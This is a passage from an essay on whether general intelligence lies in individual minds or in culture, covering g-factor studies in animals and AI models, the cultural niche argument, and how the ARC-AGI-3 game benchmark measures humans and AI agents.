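The researcher rescales the scores so that each of the four tasks has a variance of 1, for a total variance of 4. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from mouse to mouse, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Every row in this table has the same total, so the best weights are equal, at 1/2 each. The variance of the weighted sum is then a quarter of the total of all sixteen numbers in the table, or 7.6 ÷ 4 = 1.9. The factor accounts for 1.9 ÷ 4 = 47.5% of the variance, and a mouse's *g* score is its value on this sum.

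Four unrelated tasks would still give a factor that accounted for 25% of the variance, because each task contributes a quarter of it. Researchers therefore often check whether their factor accounts for more variance than one from randomly shuffled scores. In humans, *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variance.

### What the test batteries found

Burkart and colleagues collected the results of such studies in animals. The table shows some of these results. The last two rows are comparisons between whole species or groups of species, not individuals.

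| Animals tested | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mice (2003) | 5 | One factor, 38% of variance |
| 241 mice (2008) | 5, plus 2 for some mice | One factor, 38%, and a separate spatial factor |
| 60 mice (2003) | 6, plus controls | No common factor |
| 30 rhesus macaques (1997) | 6 | One factor, 48% |
| 106 chimpanzees (2010) | 15 | Two factors |
| 99 chimpanzees (2014) | 13 | One factor |
| 24 groups of primates (2006) | 9 types of experiment | One factor, 85% by a different method |
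| 62 primate species (2011) | 5 types of behaviour | One factor, 65% |

The evidence is strongest for mice. In the usual set of tests, they learn to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, tell odours apart and find their way through a maze and a pool of water. To check whether the high scorers were just fitter or calmer, Louis Matzel and colleagues took 21 other measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, balance and reactions to stress. Neither physical fitness nor fear explained *g*. Mice that explored more had higher scores, but a drug that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without learning any better.

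*General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, mentions the objection that several tasks in a battery may depend on the same mechanism, such as associative learning. If so, four of the mouse tasks could all measure how quickly a mouse links a cue to an outcome. Premise 2 already allows for a broad ability of this kind, because an animal can have it and still need training for each new situation. However, associative learning alone does not easily explain why mice with high *g* scores were also better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones, and at searching a complex maze efficiently.

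Studies of chimpanzees have produced contradictory results. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a battery of physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. Their 2010 analysis of 15 of the tasks found one factor for spatial tasks in the chimpanzees and another for a mixture of physical and social tasks. In the children, it found separate spatial, physical and social factors. Neither group showed a *g* factor. Since *g* is one of the most replicated findings in human psychology, its absence in the children suggests that the battery or the analysis was partly responsible. Burkart and colleagues point out that scores on some tasks varied little, and that human intelligence tests usually leave out social tasks.

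In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and did find a common factor. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in it, and the results held when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. But some tasks were almost unrelated to the factor, with correlations ranging from 0.05 to 0.61 across the tasks.

Whether a study finds a general factor, *g*, can depend on how the researcher handles the factors statistically. After extracting several factors, a researcher can rotate them, recombining them so that each task depends mainly on one. In the invented mouse data, the factor behind all four tasks accounts for 47.5% of the variance, and the next one, which separates maze and puzzle from smell and memory, accounts for 22.5%. Rotation turns these into a maze-and-puzzle factor and a smell-and-memory factor with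 35% each, so the general factor no longer appears, although the scores have not changed. Similarly, the rotated analysis of Hopkins's chimpanzees seemed to show no *g*, while the unrotated one did. Burkart and colleagues recommend leaving factors unrotated when looking for *g*.

Small samples and unreliable tests make it easy to miss a common factor. If a monkey has to choose between two cups, it gets the food half the time by guessing and may not bother to remember where the food is. Its score will then be a poor measure of its memory and will correlate weakly with scores on other tests. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* notes that low correlations in earlier ape studies might reflect either imprecise measurement or a real lack of shared abilities.

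Estimates of *g* can also depend on which tasks are combined, as *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports that an individual's performance can vary between new versions of similar tasks, which affects explanations based on a single factor. Even so, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) used 11 tasks and found a common factor in just 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* notes that most bird species tested so far have also shown a common factor, though song sparrows had two.

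### Comparing whole species

In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues asked whether some primates are better than others at everything. They combined published results from nine types of laboratory experiment, such as reaching around obstacles and learning that a rule has been reversed. A single factor accounted for most of the differences between the 24 groups of primates, and the great apes scored highest. Burkart and colleagues describe the 85% in the table in two ways, as the share of species rankings that the factor predicted and as a share of variance, so comparing it directly with the other percentages could be misleading.

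Instead of running laboratory tests, Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and getting at hidden or protected food in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one tended to have many of the others, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variance. This factor correlated with brain size and with Deaner's factor, even though the two groups had used entirely different data. If each species had only a set of modules suited to its own way of life, there would be little reason for such different measures to agree.

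Researchers who compared individuals from several species in one analysis did not find this pattern. In *A Modular Mind?* (2012), Federica Amici and colleagues analysed data from 99 animals of seven species and found that the results depended mostly on the species and the type of task. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores contain more chance variation than species averages do, and that closely related species may differ too little in general ability for it to stand out from their other differences. For example, chimpanzees and orangutans are more inclined than gorillas and bonobos to extract hidden food, which could help them on some tasks but not others.

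This explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason to interpret the high percentages cautiously. A sample that ranges from lemurs to great apes will produce a larger common factor than one made up of similar species. A wide range of ages can have the same effect within a species. The macaques in the table included both young adults and very old animals, and *g* declined with age, so part of the 48% probably comes from ageing, which impairs several abilities at once.

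Burkart and colleagues conclude that both human and animal minds combine inherited modules with general abilities. They add that a learned skill can look like an inherited module. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools automatically treat a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. An observer who saw only the first group might mistake a learned habit for an instinct and underestimate how much of the animals' behaviour depends on general learning.

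### Why a common factor is not the same as generality

Animals' scores on different tasks can correlate even without a general ability. In a commentary published with the review, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argue that harmful mutations often damage several parts of the brain. Animals with more of these mutations would do worse on most tasks, even if their minds consisted only of separate modules. In an early study that found a common factor in rats, researchers had exposed some of the animals before birth to a drug that stunts brain growth. *g* correlated with brain weight in the exposed rats, but a smaller brain could also have impaired many separate modules.

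In another commentary, Ruben Arslan and colleagues agree that we should expect some correlation between abilities even without general intelligence. They point out that human intelligence also correlates with health and height, which nobody would explain by reasoning ability. They also note that the review mentions no group of animals in which a well-designed search failed to find *g*. If *g* were found in every species, including those with very inflexible behaviour, we would learn little from it about what makes a mind flexible.

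Overlap in the processes that tasks use is also enough to produce a common factor, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose a brain has 100 independent processes and each task uses a random 50 of them. Two tasks will share 25 processes on average. If every process matters equally, their scores will correlate at 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, even though no process is used in every task.

The more basic problem is that *g* concerns differences between individuals, while generality is the range of situations that a mind can handle. Suppose one animal in a species scores 10% on every task in a large battery, another 20% and a third 30%. Their scores on different tasks are perfectly correlated, so a single factor accounts for all the variance, but none of them can do much. In a second species, every animal scores between 70% and 90% on every task, but scores on different tasks are uncorrelated. The second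 species is far more general, even though it has no *g* factor.

Experimenters also tend to leave out tasks that every animal fails, because scores that do not vary cannot correlate with anything. A species' *g* factor therefore shows little about the limits of its abilities. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar criticism and proposes judging an individual by whether it can solve all kinds of task up to a given level of difficulty.

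The species comparisons come closer to measuring generality, because they show that some primates do better than others on many different tasks. But they cover only tasks that researchers thought suitable for primates, and Arden and Zietsch point out that even a smart elephant would be bad at what bats do.

A more direct test would be to train animals to solve a problem in one domain, measure how well they apply the solution in another, and check whether those with higher *g* scores do better. Burkart and colleagues knew of no such study in rodents or primates in 2017. The existing evidence makes it unlikely that mammals have only unrelated abilities, but it does not show that they can cope with situations very different from any they have experienced.

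### The common factor in AI models

AI models also have a common factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated language models as the individuals and benchmarks as the tests. His five main benchmarks covered general knowledge, arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and science. Across the 19 models with scores on all five, one factor accounted for 90% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a factor that accounted for 75% in 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, though some benchmarks with similar content were still correlated after accounting for it.

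These figures are much higher than the human 40%, but that does not make the models more general than people. Newer models are usually better at everything, so release date produces correlations, much as age does in macaques. When Krakauer removed this trend, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. The models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that explained about 66% of the variance in 591 models, prefer to call it achievement rather than intelligence.

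Krakauer thinks the models are becoming more specialised. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. Among four later models it accounted for only 64%, but four models are too few to establish a trend. He also reports that the benchmarks became mostly negatively correlated once he removed the common factor. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the calculation itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks contribute about equally to a factor, what remains of each model's scores after removing that factor must add up to roughly zero, so the remaining correlations will average about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

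As with animals, a task that all the models fail would not affect the factor. Some models could consistently outperform others on exam questions and programming problems, even if all of them failed at an unfamiliar game.

### Small advantages and large achievements

Laland and Seed reviewed research on memory, planning, tools, problem solving, social understanding and communication. They concluded that no single trait unique to humans explains human cognitive performance, and described humans as "flexible cognitive all-rounders". Some animals match or exceed humans in particular skills, but no other species consistently does better across many domains.

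Whether a trait counts as unique to humans depends partly on how finely one divides it. Laland and Seed accept that only humans have language in the full sense. But some birds learn their songs, monkeys can learn fixed sequences, and apes trained to use symbols can ask for what they want. Language as a whole therefore seems to differ in kind from what other animals have, though most of its components seem to differ in degree.

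Laland and Seed also find little evidence so far that humans are vastly better than other animals at domain-general thinking, meaning the use of the same mental processes across many types of problem, partly because few experimenters have compared such processes directly. In 2007 a highly trained young chimpanzee beat university students at remembering where things had appeared on a screen. When other researchers gave students equivalent training, the students did substantially better than the chimpanzee. Laland and Seed still consider a large general human advantage possible, since the human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's.

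If humans differ only modestly from other animals in each ability, their greater achievements need explaining. Laland and Seed argue that human abilities strengthen each other as a child develops. Language, for instance, lets people tell each other what they expect to happen and correct each other's plans. Children need years to gain these benefits. When they have to make a tool by themselves, they do not seem to outperform other flexible tool users until they are eight or nine. One such task is making a hook from a piece of wire, which a New Caledonian crow has also done.

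Modest advantages also compound when a project has many steps. Suppose one individual completes each step correctly 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and a ten-step project fails if any step fails. The first is only one and a half times as reliable at each step, but finishes the project about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), compared with 0.6% for the second (0.6¹⁰). Someone who saw only the finished projects might well conclude that the two had different kinds of mind.

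This calculation shows only that a difference of degree could be enough. If Penn and colleagues are right that only humans can reason about abstract roles, other animals would fail at some steps every time, and being more reliable at other steps would not help them. The calculation also assumes that each individual starts from nothing. If people can build on steps that others have completed, they can finish much longer projects without being any better at each step.

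## How much of human adaptability comes from culture

Premise 4, which places the human advantage in individual minds, is doubtful if people get further than other animals mainly by building on each other's work. The main rival view is that most of the advantage comes from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until they have more than any one person could invent.

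### The argument from inherited know-how

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) begin *The cultural niche* with the fact that humans live in a wider range of places than any other land vertebrate, which also seems to support premise 1. By 5,000 years ago, humans had reached almost every habitat on land except Antarctica and some islands, and local genetic changes played only a small part in this. Boyd and colleagues argue that each habitat demands far more know-how than one person could discover in a lifetime, and that people survive because they learn it from others. If this is right, the ability to live almost anywhere belongs mainly to populations, and a person cut off from every population would have little of that ability.

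Their main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit people called the Netsilik have lived there for almost a thousand years. They and their neighbours sewed parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and heated their snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat. They had no wood suitable for a long bow, so they made short ones and lashed a web of sinew to the back, where a bow stretches as it bends. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, feel out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, and hang down over the opening. The hunter then waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

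In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that ice trapped the ships at King William Island and all 129 men eventually died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik lived on the island, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, but according to Boyd and colleagues he had the Netsilik teach him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. His crew survived and became the first to sail the whole passage. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes other explorers who could not hunt, find water or make fire in places where foragers had done so for centuries.

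Franklin's expedition was an imperfect test of what intelligence can achieve without local knowledge, because it had far more people to feed than a small Netsilik camp, and lead from the tinned food may have poisoned the men. A small, healthy group might have done better even without that knowledge.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a more telling case because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. From then until about 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived, the group had no kayaks, bows or proper fish spears. They remembered that the tools had existed, and their population shrank without them, but nobody reinvented them in those forty years.

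Both cases are good evidence that human intelligence alone is not enough to live in the Arctic. It still matters, because Amundsen needed it to learn from the Netsilik, and a chimpanzee in the same camp could not have learned to sew a parka. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they deny that this explains how people came to live in so many places.

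### When copying helps

Writers who give individual reasoning the main role also accept that people learn from each other. They treat copying mainly as a way to save effort, because once one person has made a discovery, others can adopt it without repeating the work. Boyd and colleagues reply that if copying only saved effort, it would not make a population any better adapted.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 points and working it out uses up 4, so someone who works it out ends up with 6. Suppose also that the environment changes in one generation out of ten, which makes the old behaviour useless. If nearly everyone works things out, a copier gets the right behaviour 90% of the time without losing those 4 points and averages 9, so copying spreads. But then copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. Copying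 stops spreading when about five people in six copy, because copiers then get the right behaviour only 60% of the time and also average 6. The population's average is then the same as it would be if nobody copied.

The outcome changes if people copy selectively. Suppose that working out the right behaviour takes 1 point from the half of each generation who happen to see a good clue and 7 points from the others, so the average deduction is still 4. If those who see the clue work it out and the rest copy someone at random, the copiers get it right about 82% of the time, and the whole population averages about 8.6 points.

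Boyd and colleagues describe two other ways copying can help. People can copy whoever is most successful, even without knowing which habits made that person successful. They can also accumulate small improvements. A small random change to a decent bow improves it about half the time, while a large one rarely does, so someone who starts from an uncle's good bow has a much easier task than someone who starts from nothing.

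The keel of the Greenland kayak developed in this way. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to steady his kayak so he could fire a gun from it. He tried trailing a line behind it, but that did not work, so he fastened a wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and its fastenings often failed. Younger hunters copied it badly, hid their crude versions below the waterline out of embarrassment, and found that these worked. Other hunters improved the design over the next fifty years.

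Boyd and colleagues point out that no single genius invented this keel. However, Reimer thought about how to solve a problem that guns had only recently created, and he borrowed the idea for his plate from a very different kind of boat rather than copying a successful neighbour. Even on the cultural account, somebody must occasionally work out a solution that others can copy.

### Young children and apes on the same tests

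Another way to test premise 4 is to compare apes with children too young to have absorbed much culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made this comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* to test the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humans have evolved special social skills that appear early in childhood, and most other distinctively human abilities develop because children use these skills to learn from other people. Children who have not yet been to school should then deal with objects about as well as apes do, but be far better at understanding others and learning from them. If humans simply had more general intelligence, children should outperform apes by similar amounts in both areas.

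The 105 two-and-a-half-year-old German children, the 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans completed the full battery of 16 tasks, which took three to five hours. Herrmann's group later searched the children's and chimpanzees' scores for a *g* factor. The table shows the average scores and some of the tasks.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
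| Keep track of food when its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Find food by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reach food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solve a problem after watching someone else do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Work out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Gesture to get hidden food | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The averages closely match the prediction of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, but they depend heavily on two tasks. The stick task was a single trial, yet it makes up a quarter of the score for understanding causes. Without it, the children would average about 73% on the physical tasks and the chimpanzees about 67%. Leaving out the task of learning by watching would cut the children's lead on the social tasks from 38 percentage points to 20. Without these two tasks, the children would no longer be level with the chimpanzees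 on physical tasks, but their lead would still be much larger on social ones.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children did better than the apes on the causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool. They also raise the possibility that humans are instead distinctive in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. The children were also better than either kind of ape at holding back an impulse, and in all three species the individuals who were good at this scored higher on the physical tasks, which looks more like a general advantage than a social one.

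The age difference makes the comparison harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two. Children who match grown chimpanzees at that age may go on to reason far better about objects, with or without much teaching. Culture had also already begun to influence the children, who had been using language for about a year.

Human experimenters ran all the tests, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues checked how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and their boldness was unrelated to their social scores, so shyness probably does not explain the gap. Apes may learn more readily from other apes, although earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was human.

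Dogs complicate the hypothesis a little. Herrmann and colleagues report that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, presumably because people have bred them to live in human company. Yet dogs have not built up any technology, so sensitivity to people's signals is not enough for an animal to take part in human culture.

### Inventing a hook

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, gave children a similar problem, with a pipe cleaner instead of wire. According to the website Cognition and Culture, very few children under five succeeded, compared with just over half at eight and 80% at ten. Bushman children in Africa, who grow up with fewer ready-made tools and more need to make their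 own, had similar success rates. In *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, only 67 of 208 French and Serbian children made a working hook before being shown how. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* reports that this ability keeps improving until age 16 or 17.

The children could bend a pipe cleaner and knew what a hook was for. From the age of four, they usually chose a hooked pipe cleaner over a straight one, and most could make a hook as soon as they had seen an adult do it. *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* compares this to tying shoelaces, which a child may have the dexterity to do long before having any chance of thinking of it alone. The cultural argument would lead us to expect children to be weak at inventing but very quick to learn.

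But the comparison with Betty was unfair to the children, because she had already used a ready-made hook on the same apparatus. In *The effect of prior experience on children's tool innovation*, Whalley, Cutting and Beck (2017) gave some children the same experience. Among four- and five-year-olds, none of the 13 without it made a hook on the first trial, compared with 9 of the 15 who had first used one. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the experience raised success from 9 of 15 to 14 of 15. The University of Birmingham's *Paper explores children's tool innovation* says that children of four to seven do at least as well as birds of the crow family, and suggests that the hardest part for them may be thinking of the solution.

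Betty may not have invented anything either. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues reported in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016) that 10 of the 18 wild-caught crows in their field experiments bent the stick tools they made. One crow wedged the stick into a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty did. Betty spent her early life in the wild, so she may have been applying a routine typical of her species to a new material. Rutz and colleagues consider rooks a more convincing case of invention. Rooks have also made wire hooks, but nobody has seen them use tools to find food in the wild.

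Apes can solve the problem too. Laumer, Call and colleagues (2018), in *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, gave five orangutans a straight wire and a basket of food in a tube. Two made hooks without first being given a ready-made one in the task. This does not show that orangutans are more inventive than seven-year-olds, because the orangutans had earlier watched an experimenter wrap the wire around a pen. They also had 15 minutes for each trial, while the children in the study by Whalley and colleagues had one minute at most. Goffin's cockatoos, a kind of parrot, have also made hooks without ever having used one.

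On this task, young children have no obvious individual advantage over apes and birds. Older children do much better, perhaps because they have had more years of culture or because their brains have matured. The Bushman children were not ahead, which is weak evidence that practice with homemade tools isn't the main cause.

### Solving a puzzle in company

The hook task measures what one child can do alone, but cumulative culture depends on groups. In 2012 Lewis Dean, Kevin Laland and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The box had three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin did so in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it in far less time. The children told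 each other what to do, copied each other's actions and sometimes gave away their rewards. Those who received more of this help got further. The researchers saw little or nothing comparable in the chimpanzees and capuchins.

The box experiments show that children share solutions more than chimpanzees do, but not that the children needed to share to succeed. The original study did not test whether a child could solve the box alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* did, and some children reached the final stage without help. This may even be evidence for premise 4, because those children did alone what almost no chimpanzee had done in a group.

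Victoria Horner, who studies social learning in chimpanzees, objects to drawing too sharp a line between them and humans. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, she says that chimpanzees can imitate and help each other, and that they show signs of teaching when they crack nuts. She accepts that humans are much better at cumulative culture and that it must be extremely rare in other species, but she does not think the data show that chimpanzees have none.

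### Does reasoning come before culture?

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli think culture cannot be the source of the uniquely human ability to reason about roles and relations, because people need that ability before they can learn much from culture. A learner must already grasp a good deal about what a teacher means and what a tool does, which in their view requires this kind of reasoning.

The psychologist Steven Pinker also gives priority to reasoning. Pinker (2013), in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, points out that humans can reason their way around the poisons, shells, stealth and speed that protect plants and animals. A hunter who understands what an animal will do can design a trap for it within a single lifetime, while the animal's species may need thousands of years to evolve a response. Pinker calls this reliance on reasoning the "cognitive niche", and he thinks language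 evolved partly because it lets people share such knowledge. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who developed the idea with him and others, contrast the "dedicated intelligence" of other animals with the "improvisational intelligence" of humans.

Boyd and colleagues suggest a way to decide between the two accounts. If improvised reasoning is the main source of human techniques, some people should understand why a technique works and teach that understanding along with the technique. If techniques mostly improve through selective copying, they should often work for reasons that none of their users know.

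Several cases fit the second prediction. In Fiji, many sea creatures contain toxins that are especially dangerous during pregnancy, and taboos forbid pregnant women to eat those species. Women in the same community observe the same taboos but explain them in different ways. People in the Americas have long cooked meat with chilli peppers, which probably protect against germs in the food, and have learned to enjoy the burning taste, which infants dislike. Laland and Seed add that even adults often understand little about how simple tools work, and that people commonly make up causal stories about technology.

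The way children copy adults suggests the same thing. As with the trap tube, they repeat an adult's useless actions, such as tapping a box before raking out a reward, while chimpanzees skip them. Skipping them is more sensible in this task, but it would make chimpanzees worse at learning a craft whose important steps are not obvious. Someone learning to prepare caribou skins, for example, cannot easily tell which of the repeated rounds of wetting, scraping and stretching they could safely skip.

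This evidence doesn't show how the techniques arose. Most people who drive a car cannot explain its engine, but the engineers who designed it could. Fijian women today may likewise be following a rule that somebody once had good reasons for, but nobody knows whether that happened. Better evidence would come from watching techniques as they improve and testing, at each step, whether the person who made the improvement could predict its effect. The history of Reimer's keel is a rare record of this kind, and it involved deliberate reasoning, copying and luck.

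A study could test the objection from Penn and colleagues by following children over several years and measuring their relational reasoning, their social skills and how much they learn from demonstrations of unfamiliar devices. If Penn and colleagues are right, children who are slow to develop relational reasoning should gain little from a demonstration even if their social skills are good. Raising an ape among people would be less useful, because if the ape learned little, Penn and colleagues could blame its poor grasp of relations, while Herrmann and colleagues could blame its weak social skills.

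The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. A lone Englishman on King William Island would probably die because he lacked the Netsilik's knowledge, and a chimpanzee in a Netsilik camp would die because it could not acquire that knowledge. Survival there requires both the knowledge and the ability to acquire it, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage is due to each. Premise 4 is true if it means that individual human minds differ from those of apes in ways that matter, but false if it means that a human mind could do most of what people do without any cultural inheritance.

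### AI models as cultural technologies

The same question arises about AI, because language models learn from what people have written. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare such models to writing, print, libraries and internet search, which let people use what others have found out. They argue that it is a mistake to treat the models as intelligent agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of many earlier applicants, and on the judgements of the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

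Shalizi (2025), a statistician who worked on the article, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing did. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who also worked on it, illustrates the idea with the folk tale of stone soup. In the John Templeton Foundation's retelling, villagers believe that magic stones made the soup good, but it was the carrots, onions and chicken they had added themselves.

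If this is right, a model's breadth is the breadth of the culture it learned from, and is no more evidence of a general mind than the range of subjects in a library. Farrell and colleagues contrast models with people and other animals, which act on a changing world, form new ideas about it and revise them when the evidence changes. They write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation", as the example of the copiers also showed. They expect models to be least accurate in situations that are new or were rare in their training data. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi explain that training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare cases, and that its output may not show when it has reached one.

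The argument is right about where the models got most of their knowledge, but AI systems now also make discoveries, which a technology that only passed on human knowledge could not do. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that language models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve old open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of computation. An earlier example is AlphaGo, a different kind of system. Kohli (2026), who leads work on AI for science at Google DeepMind, recalls that some of its winning moves went against centuries of human wisdom about Go. AlphaGo had learned partly by playing against itself, which gave it experience that no human record contained.

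The historian Dan Cohen replies that people had already posed the mathematical questions, and that one mathematician, Paul Erdős, had come up with a great many of them. That is a fair point about who chose the problems, but human mathematicians also spend much of their time on inherited questions, and nobody says that a person who settles one of Erdős's conjectures has merely passed on what Erdős knew. Collas objects instead that theorems are only a residue of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding. His objection is about the purpose of mathematics, and he does not deny that the machines found the proofs.

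These models are therefore like human mathematicians in that they learn from a large body of existing knowledge and sometimes add to it. Their discoveries are weaker evidence of how they cope when existing knowledge is of little use, because mathematics has one of the richest written records of any subject. An environment with rules that nobody has written about would be a harder test for both people and AI agents.

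## AI agents in unfamiliar games, compared with people

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games. The foundation invented the games' rules so that nobody would have written about them. The benchmark tests the first half of premise 5, that AI agents now match or exceed people in the breadth of unfamiliar situations they can handle. The best AI models scored below 1% at release, and several scored above 97% by November.

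### How a game works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or select a cell. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help. The player gets a short text instruction to win, but no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning.

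In the public game cd82, for example, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a target pattern. By trying the keys, a player will find that one turns the container and another dips it in paint. The player then has to work out that the direction the container faces determines which side gets the new colour. The player isn't told that the aim is to copy the pattern, and has to guess that too. The player can plan a series of turns and dips that reproduces the pattern only after working all this out.

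Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier, so each new level is a kind of transfer test. A player who got through the first level by luck, or with a mistaken idea of the rules, will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

The designers used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". As in Chollet's earlier puzzles, players need only the sort of knowledge that infants have. These restrictions remove many of the cues that helped people in the experiments by Dubey and colleagues, where players could recognise objects such as keys and ladders. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. They also required that a program pressing keys at random for a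 million steps never complete a level after the introductory one.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, using 55 to test companies' models and 55 for a yearly contest. The private games are harder and were designed to share few rules with the public ones.

### What "humans score 100%" means

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it announced that humans score 100% and the most advanced AI scores 0.26%. The human figure comes from a study of members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants. Each came for 90 minutes and received about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished. Nobody mentioned AI to them. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and half of all attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes.

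About ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. "100%" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, though no single person had to solve them all. All ten players finished the public game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Players completed 145 of the 342 published attempts at the 25 public games, or about 42%. Many of the other attempts came close. In bp35, for instance, four players finished eight of the nine levels.

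Selection also partly explains the figure. A game that too few people could finish went back to its developer, so the benchmark contains no games that are easy for a machine and nearly impossible for a person. Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly object that this makes people look more general than they are. The selection favours people, so it cannot explain a result in which machines do better.

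### Counting actions

The benchmark measures action efficiency, meaning how many actions a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game, compared with people. For each level, the human baseline, h, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The foundation first used the second-best player instead, but found that one lucky run could then set the standard for everybody else. If an AI agent needs a actions, its score for the level is

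min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

Suppose the human baseline is 40 actions and the agent takes 80. The ratio is 0.5, which is squared to give a score of 25%. Squaring penalises wasteful play more heavily, since the ratio alone would give 50%. An agent that took 200 actions would score 4%. The foundation stops agents at that point, five times the human baseline, because letting them continue would cost a lot and hardly change the result.

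Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last in a five-level game. An agent that matched the human baseline on the first four levels but took 80 actions on the fifth, where the baseline was 40, would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 75% for the game. If it never finished the fifth level, it would score 10 ÷ 15 = 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

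An agent that beats the human baseline can score more than 100% on a level, which can make up for a lower score on another level in the same game. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. No game can score more than 100%. A perfect total therefore requires finishing every level, but not beating the human baseline on each one.

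Action efficiency counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can write pages of reasoning between two key presses without lowering its score. It measures how much experience of a game a player needs, but not how much time or computing power the player needs to use that experience.

### Why the early models failed

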